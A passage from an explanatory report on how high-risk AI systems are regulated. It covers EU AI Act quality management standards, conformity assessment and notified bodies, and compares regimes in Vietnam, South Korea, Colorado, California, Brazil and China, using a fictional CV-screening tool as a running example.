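| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Responsible management of AI | The Act's fixed duties for each high-risk product |
| ISO 13485 | Makers of medical devices and their suppliers | Safe devices that meet regulations | Procedures for fundamental rights and training data |
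| EN 18286 | Providers of AI systems | Compliance with the AI Act | Evidence that the product itself meets Articles 9 to 15 |

The CEN-CENELEC draft differs from ISO 9001 mostly in what it means by "quality". It defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. The customer for the CV tool is the city, which may be satisfied with a tool that delivers shortlists on time but wrongly rejects women who took parental leave.

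ISO 13485 has a more similar purpose, because it was also written with regulators in mind. The draft recommends that makers of medical devices build the AI requirements into their existing ISO 13485 processes. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that where product law already requires a quality management system, the provider may include the AI Act's elements in it. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could therefore keep one procedure for complaints and add a step for possible breaches of fundamental rights.

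An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance, because ISO/IEC 42001 did not become a harmonised standard. It is the easiest standard to mistake for proof of compliance, since it is about AI and outside bodies certify against it. The draft also adapts some of its text, for example on management's commitment and on correcting faults. But according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the text lawmakers had adopted.

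One reason for the mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose from an annex of controls, provided it justifies leaving out the rest. These controls include procedures for data quality and for reporting concerns. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave this kind of decision to the provider. The thirteen elements of Article 17 are compulsory, so a firm cannot drop incident reporting even if it considers incidents unlikely.

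The organisation also chooses what its management system covers. A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customer-service chatbot while the team that builds its CV tool works outside the system. Even if the certificate covers the CV tool, it shows only that the firm manages AI according to ISO/IEC 42001, with objectives it set itself. An auditor under Article 17 would have to check the remaining legal duties separately.

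The certificate is still useful, because a firm that has one will already train staff, audit itself and record how it dealt with past mistakes. The draft includes tables that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so such a firm can see where to start.

### Relief for small firms and banks

The 2026 amendments changed Article 17(2) so that the quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size, in particular for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps". SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and small mid-caps fewer than 750, and both must also stay within financial limits. Whatever its size, a provider must still apply the rigour and protection needed to make its product comply. In a firm of twelve people, the same person could keep the risk file and handle incidents, and the testing procedure could be two pages long. But if 200 people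 are too few to reveal discrimination in the firm's CV tool, its small size would not justify testing on 200 instead of 8,000.

SMEs may also comply with certain elements in a simplified way under Article 63, an option previously open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The Commission must write guidelines specifying these elements, though the article sets no deadline. Small mid-caps and SMEs with "partner" or "linked" enterprises do not qualify. A start-up that is 30% owned by a large software company would normally have a partner enterprise and so not qualify.

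SMEs and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The form could save these companies more work than the changes to Article 17, since every product needs its own documentation.

The amendments left the rule for banks in Article 17(4) unchanged. EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of banks and some other financial institutions. If such an institution is the provider of a high-risk system, complying with those governance rules counts as fulfilling most of Article 17. The exceptions are points (g), (h) and (i), which cover risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. A bank that writes its own credit-scoring program benefits from this rule, but an ordinary software firm that sells one to the bank does not.

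The exceptions make sense because much of banking regulation exists to keep banks solvent, and a program that wrongly refuses good borrowers from one ethnic group may cost the bank very little. Banking rules are less clearly a good substitute for points (d) and (f), on testing and data management. The bank's product must still meet the Act's requirements for data and accuracy, but the bank has more freedom in how it organises the work.

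### Does certification make products safer?

Critics often object that management-system audits check paperwork rather than safety. A firm could write a procedure with a lenient limit, follow it and pass the audit. It could also deceive the auditor, as the French company PIP did when it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while holding a certificate for its quality system.

Honest audits miss problems too, because auditors check only a sample. Suppose the firm released 60 product updates last year and skipped the bias test for three of them. An auditor who checks ten updates at random has a 57% chance of missing all three.

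Research on older standards gives the objection some support, since it links certification much more clearly to commercial success than to safety. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

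This is only indirect evidence about AI. ISO 9001 is not a workplace safety standard, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising. Well-run companies may also be more likely to adopt it, and matching companies on size and industry cannot fully correct for this.

Direct inspection has better evidence behind it. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator randomly chose to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs fell by 26%. Random selection makes it much more likely that the inspections caused the improvement. But these inspectors looked at actual hazards and could impose penalties, which an ordinary certification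 auditor cannot do.

A third study is more favourable to management systems, and it measures compliance with government regulations, which is closer to the aim of EN 18286. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, improved compliance. This standard was also voluntary, so they had to separate its effect statistically from existing differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't. They suggested that joining worked because certification improved a facility's reputation, which gave managers a reason to spend money on compliance.

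These studies suggest that a management system can help an organisation obey the law, but that a certificate is weak evidence of a particular product's safety. Nobody has comparable results for EN 18286, because the duties it supports do not apply yet.

Defenders of process audits reply that a single test covers one version on one day, while the firm retrains its model every month, and that it gives no information about earlier tests. Suppose the true gap between the error rates for women and men is exactly three percentage points. The firm's rule requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below three points, so the tool would pass only about one time in 40. But if the firm repeats the test on ten fresh samples and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 22%. The final report would look the same as an honest one, so an auditor would need the log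 of all test runs to notice the other nine.

This reply is convincing only if the log is complete. A firm that wants to hide nine failed tests can leave them out of the log. An auditor of the quality management system should therefore rerun some of the tests, preferably on data the firm has not seen, and compare the results with the firm's records. Article 17 does not require a firm that checks its own system to do this, so whether anyone does it depends largely on who carries out the conformity assessment.

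## When must an outside body check a high-risk system in the EU?

Article 43 of the AI Act sets the conformity assessment procedure for each high-risk system. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the firm that built the system carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. This applies to a CV tool, for example, even though it can keep people from getting jobs.

Suppose the same firm also sells a helpline program that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry, so that a bank can answer angry callers first. This is emotion recognition, one of the three biometric uses in point 1 of Annex III. The others are remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive traits. If the high-risk rules applied today, the firm would need a notified body to check the helpline program but not the CV tool.

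### The path through Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules of 2024, and the Omnibus has since replaced only the paragraph on products. A provider can find its procedure by answering up to three questions:

1. Is the system a product covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, or a safety component of one? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that product law, even if Annex III also lists the system's use.
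2. If not, does the use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as education, employment or credit? If so, the provider assesses the system itself under Annex VI.
3. If the use is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements for the system? If so, it may choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body. If not, it needs a notified body, which works under Annex VII.

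The Commission can adopt technical rules called "common specifications" when standards are missing, and these count like standards here. If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system that needs an outside check, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Otherwise, the provider may choose any notified body.

In November 2026 the helpline firm still needed a notified body under the third question, because the risk management standard was still a draft and EN 18286 does not cover the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Once the Official Journal cites standards for all those requirements, the firm could follow them and assess itself too. No use in Annex III would then need an outside check, as long as its provider followed the standards in full.

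### What self-assessment involves

Under Annex VI, the provider carries out three checks. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, registers the AI system in the EU's database.

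For the CV tool, the firm therefore compares its own test results with its own three-point limit and files the outcome. Nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the city starts sorting applications. National authorities can demand it, however, and breaches of a provider's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex VI is also a one-time check. The provider must keep monitoring its product after sale, but no outside body regularly checks whether it does.

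### AI inside regulated products

Most EU product laws take their procedures from a set of eight standard modules, labelled A to H. In Module B, for example, a notified body examines a product's design, and in Module C the manufacturer then ensures that its products match that design. In Module H, the notified body instead audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. The laws on medical devices have their own procedures.

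Legislators wrote most of these laws before anyone expected AI in the products. Jacobs and colleagues mapped which procedures each law allows and found that several, including the combination of Modules B and C, involve no audit of the quality management system. Under the 2024 text, a notified body could therefore approve a product's AI without looking at how the manufacturer retrains it. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added that audit, but according to the same analysis it would also have allowed some products to pass without an examination of the AI itself.

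The final text of the Omnibus avoids both problems. A notified body that assesses the software controlling a lift's doors must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and may demand further tests.

Some product laws, such as those for toys and certain boats, let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option, but only for manufacturers who have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Adding high-risk AI to a toy therefore doesn't automatically require an outside check.

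The rules still leave a gap for custom-made medical devices. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and the law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from one, however dangerous they are. Jacobs and colleagues explain that AI used as a safety component of such a device therefore escapes both the outside check and the high-risk requirements. They call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make.

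Legislators disagreed about how far the AI Act should apply to products. They had expected to agree on the Omnibus in late April 2026, but disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The eventual agreement made two concessions to manufacturers. It moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirements.

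### What a notified body does

The European Commission's *Annex VII* divides the work into an examination of the quality management system and an examination of the product's technical documentation.

To have its quality management system assessed, the firm submits the system's documentation, a list of all the AI systems it covers and the technical documentation for each. If the helpline program and the CV tool share a quality management system, the notified body also receives the CV tool's file, although it does not have to certify that tool. The body then decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the firm later wants to change that system, it has to tell the body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

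For the second, the body reads the helpline program's documentation. If the firm reports that the program labels 4% of calm callers as angry, the body may ask for the same figure broken down by accent, and the firm must then supply it or run the test. If the firm's tests do not satisfy the body, the body must run adequate tests itself. It also gets full access, which can be remote, to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its task.

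An outside body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), only if it needs that access to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. It must give reasons for its request, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply. If the program analyses speech, the body would probably test it on 2,000 recordings of calm speakers with different accents before asking for any parameters.

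If the program meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate; otherwise it must refuse and explain why in detail. When the training data are at fault, the firm must retrain the model before it applies again. The firm may not apply to two bodies at the same time, and must declare in writing that it has not done so. After a refusal, the firm could try a second body, but Article 45 of the Act requires notified bodies to inform each other of refusals.

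Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III use and at most five years for AI in a product. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. The outside body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time.

During those four years, a firm that retrains its model every month will release 48 versions. This makes the surveillance audits important. In these audits, the body checks that the firm still applies its quality management system. The firm must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI, and the auditors may run new tests on the certified program. Annex VII describes these audits as "periodic" but sets no frequency.

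### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the customer who already uses it. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses its own system decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment.

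The exemption for changes planned in advance matters most for systems that keep learning after sale. The provider must have described these changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment. For example, the firm could write that it will retrain the helpline program each month on new calls and release a version only if, in every accent group, it labels at most 6% of calm callers as angry. Versions within that limit need no new assessment. A version that also guesses whether callers are lying would need one, because its purpose has changed.

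If such a limit lets each version be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before, the error rate could rise from 4% to 10% over 12 releases. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but Article 43 doesn't require one. Someone therefore has to spot the weak rule at the first assessment, and for the CV tool that person would have to work for the firm.

### How a body becomes a notified body

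Each member state must have at least one *notifying authority*, which examines and monitors the bodies that want to carry out conformity assessments. A testing or certification company applies to the authority in its own country. If it passes, the state formally notifies the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the company. *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only bodies notified in this way may carry out conformity assessments under the Act. The Commission and other states have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it is not.

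Accreditation is the preferred way for an outside body to prove its competence. For work under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends the standard for product certifiers over the one for management system auditors, because the work includes judging a product's documentation. Jacobs and colleagues note that this recommendation is not binding.

A body's designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The Omnibus added a list of codes for product laws, biometric uses and underlying technologies. To assess the helpline program, a body would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for systems that process signal and audio data. Experience testing software for X-ray images would not qualify a company to certify voice software.

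Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessment staff may not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. But the provider usually chooses and pays the body, an arrangement that has contributed to failures with medical devices.

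The Omnibus created an exception for some large companies. The AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside check, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly but apparently no longer chooses it.

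### How many notified bodies are there?

It is unclear how many bodies had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026, but the evidence suggests a shortage. In October 2025, *Euro Roundup* reported a warning from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, that too few organisations were available to review AI devices and that this could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025). Team-NB's members would do these reviews, so they know the problem well, but they also gain from easier designation.

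Many member states had not finished appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies and supervise the market. On 17 June 2026, the tracker artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the status of these appointments as clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had appointed neither a notifying authority nor a market surveillance authority.

The Omnibus tries to speed up designation. A body that wants to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law can file one application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. The Commission also planned guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies, according to its proposal on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

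Notified bodies for regulated products may also assess AI in those products before they have an AI Act designation, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for a designation by January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus entered into force. The law is unclear about whether they may continue without a designation after that date. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months. On that reading, the power would end about six months before the rules for products begin.

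### Should providers assess themselves?

Critics object that self-assessment lets the party with the most to gain judge its own system. In the fictional bias test, the CV tool passed by a tenth of a percentage point. A firm that badly needed the sale could have found a reason to exclude a few CVs that hurt its result, and no outsider would have had to look at the data.

Jacobs and colleagues object on more technical grounds that a product that keeps learning, or whose workings nobody can inspect, may behave differently a year after its assessment. They conclude that a reliable assessment has to include the organisation behind the product and continue while the product is in use. They work for Germany's accreditation body, whose role would grow with more outside checks, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who does the monitoring.

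In its 2021 proposal, the Commission defended self-assessment mainly by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It expected internal checks, combined with strong enforcement after sale, to be enough for the time being. It also argued that providers know their own systems best. Recital 125 of the final Act accordingly limits outside checks "at least in an initial phase".

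Providers' greater knowledge of their own systems is a weak reason to let them do the checking themselves. Companies also know their finances better than any accountant does, and they still need auditors. Annex VII addresses this gap by giving the notified body documents, data and the power to demand tests.

The argument that auditors aren't ready yet is better, since requiring checks with too few auditors would mostly cause delays. But it justifies postponing the requirement, not a permanent exemption. It also relied on strong enforcement after sale, and in June 2026 most member states had not clearly appointed the authorities responsible for that enforcement. And auditors won't gain much experience with hiring tools while no provider of those tools needs an outside audit.

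The current boundary is also hard to justify by the size of the harm. An applicant may lose a job if the CV tool misjudges them, while a caller misjudged by the helpline program waits a few minutes longer. Biometric systems raise other concerns, such as surveillance, which may explain why legislators singled them out.

The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment under Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III without new legislation. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Surveillance audits for hiring and credit tools would be a reasonable first step, because they address the weakest part of Annex VI without delaying every product before sale. However, scholars have also criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

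### The case for and against the delay

The start date for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives providers 16 more months. The start date for AI in products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which gives providers 12 more months.

The Omnibus justifies the delay by arguing that starting on time would have raised costs too much because standards and authorities were behind schedule. This argument is strong for the helpline program, which needs a notified body without complete standards. If no body had the right designation, the firm could not have legally sold the program.

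The case is weaker for the CV tool, which never needed a notified body. Standards are voluntary, so the firm could have assessed the tool in August 2026 by working out itself how to meet each requirement, though this would have been expensive and uncertain, especially for a small firm.

The delay also harms the people these systems judge. In the fictional city, the first version of the CV tool would wrongly leave out 900 qualified applicants a year, compared with 435 after the redesign and the recruiters' rereading. If the firm waits for the new deadline to make these changes, the city would leave out about 620 more qualified people over the 16 months.

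Some of the effect could last much longer because of the Act's rule for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so if the firm lawfully sells one copy of the CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the city, must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a supermarket chain could use the old design indefinitely.

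Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of exempt systems. The rule also gives providers a reason not to fix a flawed design. Removing career breaks from the CV tool's inputs would make it fairer, but might count as a significant change and bring the tool under the Act. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, which the Act defines by comparison with the original conformity assessment. An older system never had that assessment, so its provider has considerable room to argue that a change is minor.

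## What do rules outside the EU require for high-risk systems?

The fictional CV tool would need no outside check before sale in Vietnam, South Korea, Colorado or California, and probably none in China. Vietnam would not class it as high-risk. In the EU, the provider also assesses such a tool itself, but must follow a detailed procedure and sign a declaration. Outside the EU, the duties range from a full risk management system to little more than a notice to applicants.

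| Regime | Uses covered | Risk programme | Outside check | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, since March 2026 | 46 listed systems, mostly in transport | Yes | Certification for six of the 46 | Suspension, fines, compensation |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | "High-impact" AI, including hiring and loans | Yes | Encouraged | Orders, then fines of up to 30 million won |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Decisions in seven areas, including hiring | No | None | Up to $20,000 per violation |
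| California, in stages from 2026 | Decisions in five areas, including hiring | A risk assessment for each use | None, but the regulator gets a summary | Up to about $8,000 per intentional violation |
| China, since 2022–23 | Public services that can influence opinion | A security assessment | The state, before launch | Orders, suspension of the service |

### Vietnam: a short list and two routes

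Vietnam's law is the closest to the EU's. Nobody may use a high-risk system without a conformity assessment, and significant changes require a new one (LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15*, 2025). The prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from an outside body. For all others, the provider may assess the system itself or hire such a body.

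Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but the list of high-risk systems did not come out until 30 June. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has 46 entries, 31 of which concern transport. Only six of the 46 need outside certification. Four of these are government systems in ethnic and religious affairs, such as one that stops benefit payments on suspicion of fraud. The other two are robots that treat patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases.

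Providers may do their own assessments of the remaining 40, which include self-driving vehicles and AI that steers aircraft away from collisions. It seems odd to require an outside check for a benefits program but not for a collision-avoidance system, though aviation's own safety certification may explain the choice.

Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems does not include hiring, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. Many entries apply only if no person reviews the output. A credit program, for example, counts as high-risk when it makes the final decision without a credit officer's independent approval and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A bank could therefore avoid the heavier duties by having an officer approve each decision. An officer who approved 300 loans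 in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, so the approval might change very little.

In Vietnam, providers of listed systems must run a risk management system. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* lists the minimum contents set by a government decree. Providers must assess risks to human rights, safety, security and public interests, check that their data are suitable and representative, design for human oversight, take measures against the risks they find, and review those measures after significant changes. The minimum does not include the EU's fixed order of measures or a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable. Vietnam requires more of public bodies in one respect, because an agency that operates a high-risk system must write an impact assessment and publish it, except for secrets and personal data.

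It is hard to tell how well the outside checks will work, as VCI Legal says it is still unclear which organisations are licensed to carry them out. Systems already in use must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

The state also inspects high-risk systems periodically, and can order a provider to suspend, recall or reassess one. If a system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must generally compensate the victim. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two agreed on this, so it has a reason to examine a system carefully before buying it.

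Vietnam's AI law leaves the size of fines to the government. VietNamNet reported that an earlier draft set them at up to 2% of yearly revenue in severe cases. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) describes fines of up to 200 million dong (under $8,000) for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026, but it is unclear whether these fines apply to violations of the AI law.

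### South Korea: firm duties, soft checks

The "high-impact" category in South Korea's AI Basic Act includes AI that significantly affects people's rights through decisions such as recruitment and loan screening, along with uses in healthcare, energy, drinking water and transport. Companies must operate a risk management plan and a plan to protect users, and must be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. They must also provide a way for people to supervise the system and keep records of what they did to make it safe.

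The act's requirements for checking systems are weaker. According to Cooley (2026), companies must "make efforts" to assess how their AI affects fundamental rights before they build it into a product. Under the act, a company should also try to obtain outside certification but may sell without it. The main incentive is public procurement, because government bodies must give priority to products that have gone through these steps. A firm that wants to sell the CV tool to a Korean city would therefore have a stronger commercial reason to pay for a certificate than a firm that sells only to supermarkets.

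If a company breaks South Korea's high-impact duties, the science ministry first orders it to correct the problem. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. ERP Today's *South Korea’s AI Basic Law Takes Effect in 2026* gives the grace period as one year.

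### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act was the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It required deployers to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state's attorney general could demand the assessments, but no outsider had to check them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of these duties, as long as they did not train the system on their own data.

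These requirements never took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, during a lawsuit against the act. The governor signed a replacement for the act on 14 May.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require a risk management programme, impact assessment or audit. It applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law.

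Under the new law, the firm that sells the CV tool must tell employers what the tool is for, what categories of data it was trained on and what limitations the firm knows about. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain what part the tool played and how to correct false data or ask for a human review. The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the score.

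The firm therefore has to disclose any bias it knows about, but this law does not require it to look for bias. A firm that never ran the test on 8,000 applicants would have nothing to disclose.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Rejected applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination law, and the 30-day notice will help them learn that a tool was involved. The new act also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so the firm cannot easily pass the risk of these lawsuits to its customers, which gives it some reason to test.

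According to Byte Back (2026), the 2024 act drew criticism for its breadth, its possible burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes the act's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, calling it "pretty aggressive". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites outside pressure, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The repeal is evidence that such duties are politically fragile, but it provides little evidence about whether they work, since no company ever had to carry them out.

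### California: an assessment on file

California regulates similar uses through privacy law. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They must weigh the benefits against harms such as discrimination, and review the assessment at least every three years. For uses that began before 2026, they have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

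The California Privacy Protection Agency does not approve these assessments. From April 2028, businesses must send it a summary, and an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business carried out the assessments. The agency or the attorney general can then demand the full assessments, which the business must supply within 30 days. From January 2027, businesses must also tell people about the technology, explain its decisions on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

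California's rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Suppose a supermarket chain uses the CV tool, but a trained recruiter reads every application and can overrule every score. California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's would, because they also cover a score or ranking that affects the outcome. If the recruiter reads only the applications it shortlists, the tool has in effect decided the rejections alone, and both states' rules apply.

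### Brazil: still a bill

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require impact assessments for high-risk systems and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue. The president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote there in June to seek an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had been postponed until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The bill was still in the lower house on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

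### China: the state does the checking

China's 2022 rules require companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the algorithms can influence public opinion. Rules from 2023 added a security assessment for generative AI services that are open to the public and can influence public opinion. In practice, companies need the regulator's clearance before they launch these services.

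The company first tests its own model. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Officials then test the model with their own questions and can withhold approval.

State examination removes two weaknesses of self-assessment, because the company cannot choose a lenient examiner or keep a bad result private. It also lets the government decide what counts as a risk, and a state examiner may have its own interests even if it is independent of the company. The standard covers discrimination, but its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes challenges to the political system.

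The CV tool would probably not need this clearance if employers used it internally, since it would not offer a service to the public. China's privacy law of 2021 instead requires organisations that make automated decisions about individuals to assess the impact themselves and keep the report for at least three years.

### Why not require an outside audit?

Supporters of internal assessments worry first about small firms. If an audit of the CV tool costs $60,000, that is 4% of yearly sales for a firm that sells $1.5 million a year, but about 0.01% for one that sells $500 million. Vietnam addresses this by helping start-ups and small firms with assessment costs and giving them free self-assessment tools.

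Critics answer that internal assessments are not always cheaper. Colorado's 2024 act would have required each deployer to do one every year. If 200 employers used the CV tool and each spent $3,000, they would pay $600,000, ten times the price of auditing the tool once. Some of the employers' work would still be needed, because a single audit would not cover how each of them uses the scores, but much of the work across their separate assessments would repeat the same questions about the same software.

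A shortage of standards is a better reason for caution. An auditor cannot sensibly pass or fail a tool if nobody has agreed how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) noted that in June 2026 companies in Vietnam were still waiting for guidance on assessment methods. However, a company that assesses itself has the same problem. Even without an agreed limit, an outsider could confirm that the company ran the test it describes and got the result it reports.

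Companies are also wary of outsiders because of trade secrets. Vietnam's law lets providers explain their systems without disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or parameters, and Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. These limits on what the public sees are reasonable, but they are a weak argument against audits. An auditor can test the CV tool for bias with a set of applications and the resulting scores, and can sign a confidentiality agreement for anything more sensitive.

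I find the best argument for internal assessments to be their timing.

Staff who assess a product while designing it can drop career breaks from its inputs before customers depend on the product, but an auditor often arrives when changes are expensive.

The weak point is that regulators see assessments only on request. If a regulator can request 4,000 assessments but asks for 20 a year, it will check the average company once every 200 years. Writing down a problem also creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have a reason to soften the wording. The agency in California will learn from the summary that an assessment exists, but not whether it is any good.

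Regulators could fix much of this by choosing files at random and rerunning the tests. If 400 of the 4,000 files contained a false result, a random check of 100 would find about ten of them and show roughly how common the problem was. Random selection also worked for the Californian safety inspections that Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied. But rerunning 100 bias tests a year would take far more staff than the 0.4 of a post that Colorado has budgeted.

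## What must developers of general-purpose models do in the EU?

The duties in Articles 9 to 17 are based on a system's intended purpose, so the CV firm knows to test its tool on job applications. The language model inside the tool has no single purpose. Customers may use it to score CVs, translate recipes or write software, and the company that trained it cannot run a bias test for every use they will think of.

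### How the Act got two tiers

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. This gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Without new rules, the firm behind the CV tool would have been responsible for a model it could not inspect, while the company that trained the model would have had no obligations to that firm.

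In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that would have regulated every foundation model directly, with the same duties for a start-up with a small model as for OpenAI. Article 28b would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks they could not reduce. Providers would also have needed a quality management system. The article gave involving independent experts as an example of a suitable method, so it is unclear whether this would have been compulsory.

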